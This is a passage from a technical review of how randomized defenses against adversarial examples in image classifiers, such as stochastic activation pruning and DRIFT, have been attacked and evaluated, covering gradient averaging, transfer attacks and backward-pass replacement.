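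This advantage could grow with depth. In the earlier example, where a gradient passes through one average unit in each of ten layers, the variance at the prescribed sample count was 97 times the squared mean. That noise came from pruning in the backward pass, so an attack that skips this pruning avoids it. Other noise can remain from SAP's random output and from changes in which units ReLU blocks.

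*MuProp* (2015), a paper on training networks with random units, describes the straight-through estimator as generally biased but low in variance. It reports that the estimator works well in practice, but that its own unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks. With SAP, the straight-through estimator is unbiased if everything after the pruned layer is linear.

### Limits of the one-layer argument

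Real networks are not linear, and errors in the gradient can build up from layer to layer. Bengio, Léonard and Courville wrote in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) that, for units that output 0 or 1 at random, the straight-through estimator gives the gradient the right sign through a single layer, but not necessarily through several.

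Even a single ReLU after the pruned layer is enough to cause an error. Suppose the next unit subtracts 0.5 from the third activation in the five-unit layer, which is 1, and applies ReLU. At $r = 5$, the third unit becomes 2.05 in 48.7% of passes and 0 in the rest. The next unit therefore outputs either 1.55 or 0, and its expected output is $h - 0.5q$. The methods give these average slopes:

| Method | Average slope |
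|---|---|
| Correct slope of the expected output | 0.84 |
| Averaging, code differentiates $q$ | 0.34 |
| Averaging, code treats $q$ as constant | 1.00 |
| No pruning backward, ReLU pattern from the pruned run | 0.49 |
| No pruning backward, ReLU pattern from the undefended run | 1.00 |

All four methods get the sign right here but the size wrong. Treating $q$ as constant no longer completely removes the systematic error, because the two omissions cancel only when the next step is linear. The two versions of the repaired attack also give quite different slopes, so it matters which one Dhillon and Carlini used.

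The one-layer argument therefore makes it plausible that gradients computed without pruning are more useful, but it does not prove that they point in the right direction in a ResNet. The evidence that they do is the 0.1% accuracy. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from removing noise and how much, if any, came from removing a systematic error.

### When replacement makes an attack worse

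Dhillon and Carlini warn that carelessly replacing the backward pass often weakens an attack. Their warning applies to the evaluation of Sabre, and there are more examples in research on purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes from an image before a network classifies it.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines the simplest substitute, which treats a purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. This works relatively well for blurring filters and JPEG compression, because both preserve most of the image's structure. It works much less well for diffusion purifiers, which reconstruct the picture with an image-generating model and make substantial, structured changes even to unaltered images. The substitute's gradient therefore doesn't match what the purifier does.

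A more elaborate substitute does not necessarily solve the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a neural network to imitate a diffusion purifier and took gradients through the imitation. On 100 images, the defended classifier kept 69% accuracy under this attack, higher than its accuracy without an attack. The experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours. The paper then attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, few enough to compute the gradient through the whole defense, and estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. The two purifiers differ in strength, so the gap does not measure the effect of the gradients alone.

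*FlowPure* (2025) also treats backward-pass replacement as the weaker of its two adaptive attacks, because the other, DiffHammer, uses exact gradients of a stand-in for the purification process. No defense in that evaluation kept more than 43% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attackers with full gradient access.

Taking gradients from the undefended network worked against SAP, though it works poorly against diffusion purifiers. A pruned layer can differ greatly from the undefended one in any single pass, but within the layer these differences average out to zero over repeated passes. A diffusion purifier's changes don't necessarily average out in this way.

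## Later tests of the defense and of newer randomized defenses

RobustML, a public list of defenses with open-source code, gives SAP's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 51% at a bound of 4/255. This matches the 50.8% that Dhillon and colleagues measured under the stronger of their two attacks at that bound, which used adversarial examples generated on the undefended network. RobustML gives 46% at 8/255, twice the bound, for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

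Two other groups have attacked versions of SAP. Neither reports using $r = m$ and averaged predictions, the settings that Dhillon and Carlini restored in 2020.

### Pruning a single layer

In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared SAP with other randomized defenses, including one of their own. Their network for CIFAR-10 had four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers of 256 units and an output layer. They applied SAP only between the two fully connected layers, whereas Dhillon and colleagues applied it after every ReLU.

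They measured how much the gradient for each pixel varies between random draws, and how often targeted PGD attacks fail. The failure rates below are averages over several bounds:

| Network | Standard deviation of the gradient | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0 | 29.18% |
| SAP, one layer | 0.034 | 29.40% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.519 | 32.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.641 | 39.92% |
| Random switching, 30 × 30 | 0.798 | 69.70% |

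SAP stopped only 0.22 percentage points more attacks than no defense. The attack failure rates near 29% come from the smaller perturbation bounds, since every attack on SAP succeeded at 8/255.

The pruning in this test was very mild. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 79.17% to 79.16%, whereas SAP-100 lowered it by 6.5 points in Dhillon and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues don't state their sample count, but they say they adjusted the strength of each defense so that all had similar accuracy. For SAP, this could have meant raising the sample count, as in the attackers' copy from 2018. With only one pruned layer, the noise also can't compound through the network. The result therefore shows that SAP in one late layer gives almost no protection, but it is weak evidence about SAP in every layer.

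Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks on SAP that account for its randomness. One averaged ten gradients per step. The other was a transfer attack, which made adversarial examples on the network without pruning and used them against the defended one. Both worked about equally well, but the transfer attack needed only a tenth as many gradients. Dhillon and Carlini found the transfer attack clearly more effective against the corrected defense. Wang and colleagues may not have seen this difference because mildly pruning one layer leaves the direct gradient almost intact.

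The paper also argues that such a transfer attack should work because, when a defense adds dropout or noise to a trained network, all the random versions derive from one original, which an attacker can use as a stand-in for them. Random switching is designed to avoid this. It splits the network into blocks, trains several copies of each block with different weights, and picks one copy per block at random for each image. Two blocks with 30 copies each give 900 possible networks, none of which is the original. Attacks that used one fixed combination of copies were less successful than attacks on the switching network itself.

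The evidence that random switching is robust also has a weakness, because the PGD attack used to test it was poorly suited to noisy gradients. The attack took 100 steps of size 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the bounds suggest, one step is larger than the whole permitted range at 8/255. Each step then moves every pixel to one edge of that range or the other, so the final image depends only on the last gradient and errors can't cancel between steps. If the step size is instead on the 0 to 255 scale, 100 steps move a pixel by at most 10, which leaves little room to correct mistakes at a bound of 8.

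### One draw instead of ten

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* includes the experiment described earlier, in which an attack with a single draw per step still fooled SAP on every image. The paper's appendix mentions neither $r = m$ nor averaged predictions for SAP.

The experiment is one of five. To compare attacks fairly, the paper measures strength as the number of steps times the number of draws per step, which is the total number of gradients:

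| Defense | Original attack | Attack with one draw per step | Success of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP (2018 settings) | 500 × 10 | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | one crop per step | 99.0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100 × 1,000 | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 100 × 40 | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

The attacker needed far fewer gradients in total against SAP and random resizing, and used just as many against noise-based detection but spread them over more steps. Averaging over many small steps can therefore have much the same effect as averaging within a step, if the step size suits the noise. Against random cropping, the attack with a single crop used a step size 100 times smaller than the original attack did.

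This equivalence may not hold for SAP with the published settings. The 2018 attack failed against that version even with over 100,000 gradients per image, so spreading those gradients out differently may not have made it succeed.

The paper does treat the prediction rule as part of a randomized defense. It lists three ways to turn many random answers into one: a majority vote, an average of the outputs, and a rule that accepts an answer only if every pass agrees. A worked example in the appendix shows how much the rule can matter. The inputs are numbers on a line, with two classes centered at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move each number by 1, and the defense adds random noise with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The last column below is calculated from the paper's formulas:

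| Classifier | Correct without attack | Still correct under attack, out of those | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, boundary adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| The same, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The noise seems to help by 11 points if one counts only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. Counted over all inputs, it doesn't help at all, because the noise alone makes the classifier misclassify some of the inputs that an attacker would have made it get wrong. A majority vote over enough passes then gives exactly the same predictions as the undefended classifier. SAP with averaged predictions doesn't revert as completely, because ReLU introduces shifts, but the example shows why researchers should report both the prediction rule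 and how they count accuracy.

### Four filters and five draws

Evaluations of newer randomized defenses usually include gradient averaging, though not always with enough random draws. *DRIFT* places four small learned filters in front of a fixed image classifier and picks one at random for each pass. The filters are trained to produce the same, correct class but to have gradients that point in different directions, so that an attack on one works poorly on the others.

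The main results against adaptive attacks use five draws per step. On a vision transformer at 4/255, robust accuracy under PGD was 56.74%. In a separate experiment on the same network, it was 57.62% with 5 draws, 44.39% with 10 and 38.57% with 20. By the paper's own measurements, the 56.74% figure is therefore about 18 points too high, and accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, the most tested.

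With only four filters, the attacker can compute the exact average gradient by running each filter once and averaging the four results, which takes less computation than five random draws. If the filters are equally likely, five draws miss at least one of them about 77% of the time, ten draws about 22% and twenty about 1%. Even when the draws include every filter, some usually get more weight in the average than others. *DRIFT* doesn't report an attack that weights all four filters equally.

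The evaluation also includes backward-pass replacement, which computes gradients as if each filter returned the image unchanged. This weakened the attack, leaving robust accuracy 3 to 9 points higher than under gradient averaging alone. The filters are differentiable, so the method replaced a useful gradient with a poorer one, a risk Dhillon and Carlini had warned about. Yet the text of *DRIFT* summarizes its results against adaptive attacks with the higher figures, such as 60.19% on a ResNet, where gradient averaging alone had left 53.78%.

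Adversarial examples made on the classifier without filters are a less independent test here than they were for SAP, because the filters were trained on such examples. Those made with ordinary PGD left the vision transformer with 74.66% accuracy. On the ResNet, those made with a variant that averages gradients from several nearby images left 53.44%, slightly less than PGD with full access to the filters and five draws. The full-access attack may therefore have been too weak on the ResNet. On the other three classifiers, it lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points more than the transferred examples did.

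The tables give no accuracy for the classifier alone under attack. They do include a version with the same filters but without the training that makes gradients disagree, and the adaptive attack cut its accuracy to below 10% on all four classifiers. The attack can therefore defeat a closely related network, but this result doesn't show whether the extra training made adversarial examples rarer or, by making gradients disagree, only made their average noisier.

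*DRIFT* also checks for gradient masking by comparing the computed gradient with the measured change in loss after a small change to the image. The two agreed closely. But each comparison uses the same random filters on both sides, so the differences between draws cancel out. The test can find a gradient that is wrong for a fixed filter, but it doesn't measure how many draws an attacker needs.

### When the transfer attack does better

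*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) tested a network in which groups of units behave like coupled oscillators. Each unit starts in a random state, and its neighbors pull that state towards their own over several rounds. The network first learns to predict one altered version of an image from another and then to classify.

Their main test is the randomized version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that users can run without tuning. It consists of two forms of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and average gradients over several random draws, here 20. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the network kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.81% on unaltered images. The same attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50 to 0.31%.

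Several further tests gave these results:

| Attack at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square, which uses no gradients | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 5 draws | 79.80% |
| AutoAttack, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 draws | 76.10% |
| PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The attack without gradients did worse than AutoAttack, as expected if the gradients were informative. The transfer attack did better than AutoAttack, which is a sign of gradient masking, and the SAP paper showed the same pattern. The transferred examples came from a ResNet-50, a completely different network, which should have made them less effective. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the result and say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce accuracy further.

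Their comparison with earlier work still uses 76.63%, which is 5.34 points higher than a diffusion purifier's 71.29% under the randomized AutoAttack. The network's accuracy under the transfer attack is already below the purifier's figure. If an attacker tried both AutoAttack and the transfer attack on each image, the network's accuracy would be between 60.4% and 70.6%, assuming that images misclassified without an attack stay misclassified. The purifier might also do worse under more attacks, so it is uncertain which of the two is more robust.

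Habibi and colleagues varied the number of steps but not the number of draws. More draws might not have changed much, because a version with fixed starting states and slightly different training settings kept 76.81%. Something other than randomness evidently stops the attack. Either the attack is broken, as Carlini and colleagues would suspect, or the network is robust to many of these perturbations. The transfer result shows that the attack misses some adversarial examples, but not how many.

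Another result fits either explanation. Each oscillator in the main network moves in two dimensions. When Habibi and colleagues increased this to four, accuracy on unaltered images rose to 92.06%, while robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They suggest that two dimensions tie neighboring units together so tightly that an attack can't push them separately. It is also possible that gradients are easier to follow in four dimensions. Testing adversarial examples from the four-dimensional network on the two-dimensional one would help distinguish the two explanations, because the networks are otherwise so similar.

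### Random scores and repeated queries

Some randomized defenses are designed to stop only black-box attackers, who can send images to a network and read the scores it returns. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all of a network's output scores by one random positive number before returning them. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted class never changes, but an attacker can no longer tell whether a small change to the image raised or lowered a score.

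With no defense, the Square attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image that Dashtbani and colleagues tried on a ResNet-18. They then had the attacker send each image to the defended network several times and average the scores. With scaling factors between 0.5 and 10, the success rate rose from 40.48% with one query to 50.50% with five and 55.48% with ten. With factors up to 1,000, it rose only from 36.34% to 42.53%. They concede that an attacker with enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

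Averaging is poorly suited to this defense, though. In the threat model that Dashtbani and colleagues describe, the service multiplies every score in an answer by the same factor and returns the scaled scores. If the original scores are 5, 3 and 1, the gap between the top two is half the gap between the first and the last. A factor of 2 changes the scores to 10, 6 and 2, but the ratio of the gaps is still one half. An attacker who tries to reduce this ratio to zero can therefore measure it without noise in a single query, however wide the range of factors.

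An attacker with a copy of the network doesn't need this. The defended and undefended networks always predict the same class, so any adversarial example for one also fools the other. The defense is not claimed to stop such an attacker.

### Which checks each evaluation included

SAP's history suggests five checks for a randomized defense. A test of someone else's defense should match its published settings and prediction rule. The attacker should also vary the number of random draws, try adversarial examples made on the undefended network, try replacing the random part in the backward pass, and confirm that the attack defeats the undefended network.

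| Evaluation | Published settings and prediction rule | Number of draws varied | Transfer from the undefended network | Backward-pass replacement | Attack defeats the undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, on SAP | No, one layer only | Small pilot test, then 10 | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, on SAP | 2018 settings | 10 and 1 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported, but it defeats the defended copy |
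| *DRIFT* | Own defense | 5, 10 and 20 | Yes | Yes | Only for a version with weaker training |
| Habibi and colleagues | Own defense | No | From a different network | Not reported | Yes, for a ResNet-50 |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | Own defense | 1 to 100 queries | Not reported | Does not apply | Yes |

Some of the gaps matter less than others. An oscillating network is built from its oscillators, so it has no undefended version to transfer attacks from, and a ResNet-50 was a reasonable source instead. A black-box attack doesn't use a backward pass, so there is none to replace. An attack that already defeats the defended network doesn't need a separate test on the undefended one.

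### Fitting the attack to the defense

A fixed list of checks can still miss the attack that works. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy they used would have been enough for all thirteen defenses they studied. They found that many researchers had tested a new defense by reusing an "adaptive" attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without considering what needed to change. They partly blame papers on attacks, which usually show only the final, successful version and leave out how the attackers found it and what else they tried. The 2018 paper that attacked SAP likewise described its attack in only a few sentences.

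k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defenses, closely resembles SAP. It keeps the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, with no randomness. A small change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly and its gradient is of little use. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient by adding random noise to the image and measuring how the output changed, using up to 20,000 noisy copies per step. Their attack succeeded on every image at 8/255. The repaired attack on SAP needed no such estimate.

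Tramèr and colleagues also advise keeping attacks simple and attacking the whole defense when it is differentiable from end to end. This rule is awkward to apply to SAP, which looks differentiable but isn't. An attacker who followed the rule literally would have started with the attack that failed. The rule's heading is looser and allows an attack on "a function close to" the full defense, which describes the repaired attack well.

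Many of the defenses they studied came with a claim that they add to the benefit of adversarial training, but several of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Dhillon and colleagues made a similar claim for SAP based on a one-step attack through SAP's own gradients, so that claim needs a new test with the repaired attack.

The newer protocols would probably have produced different estimates of SAP's robustness. The randomized AutoAttack with 20 draws relies on gradient averaging, like the 2018 attack that stalled on the corrected defense, and could well have overestimated SAP's robustness. Replacing the backward pass through SAP's pruning layers, as *DRIFT* did with the filters, would have amounted to the repaired attack, which left 0.1% accuracy. This technique weakened the attack on the filters, but that would have been a bad reason to leave it out of a test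 of SAP.
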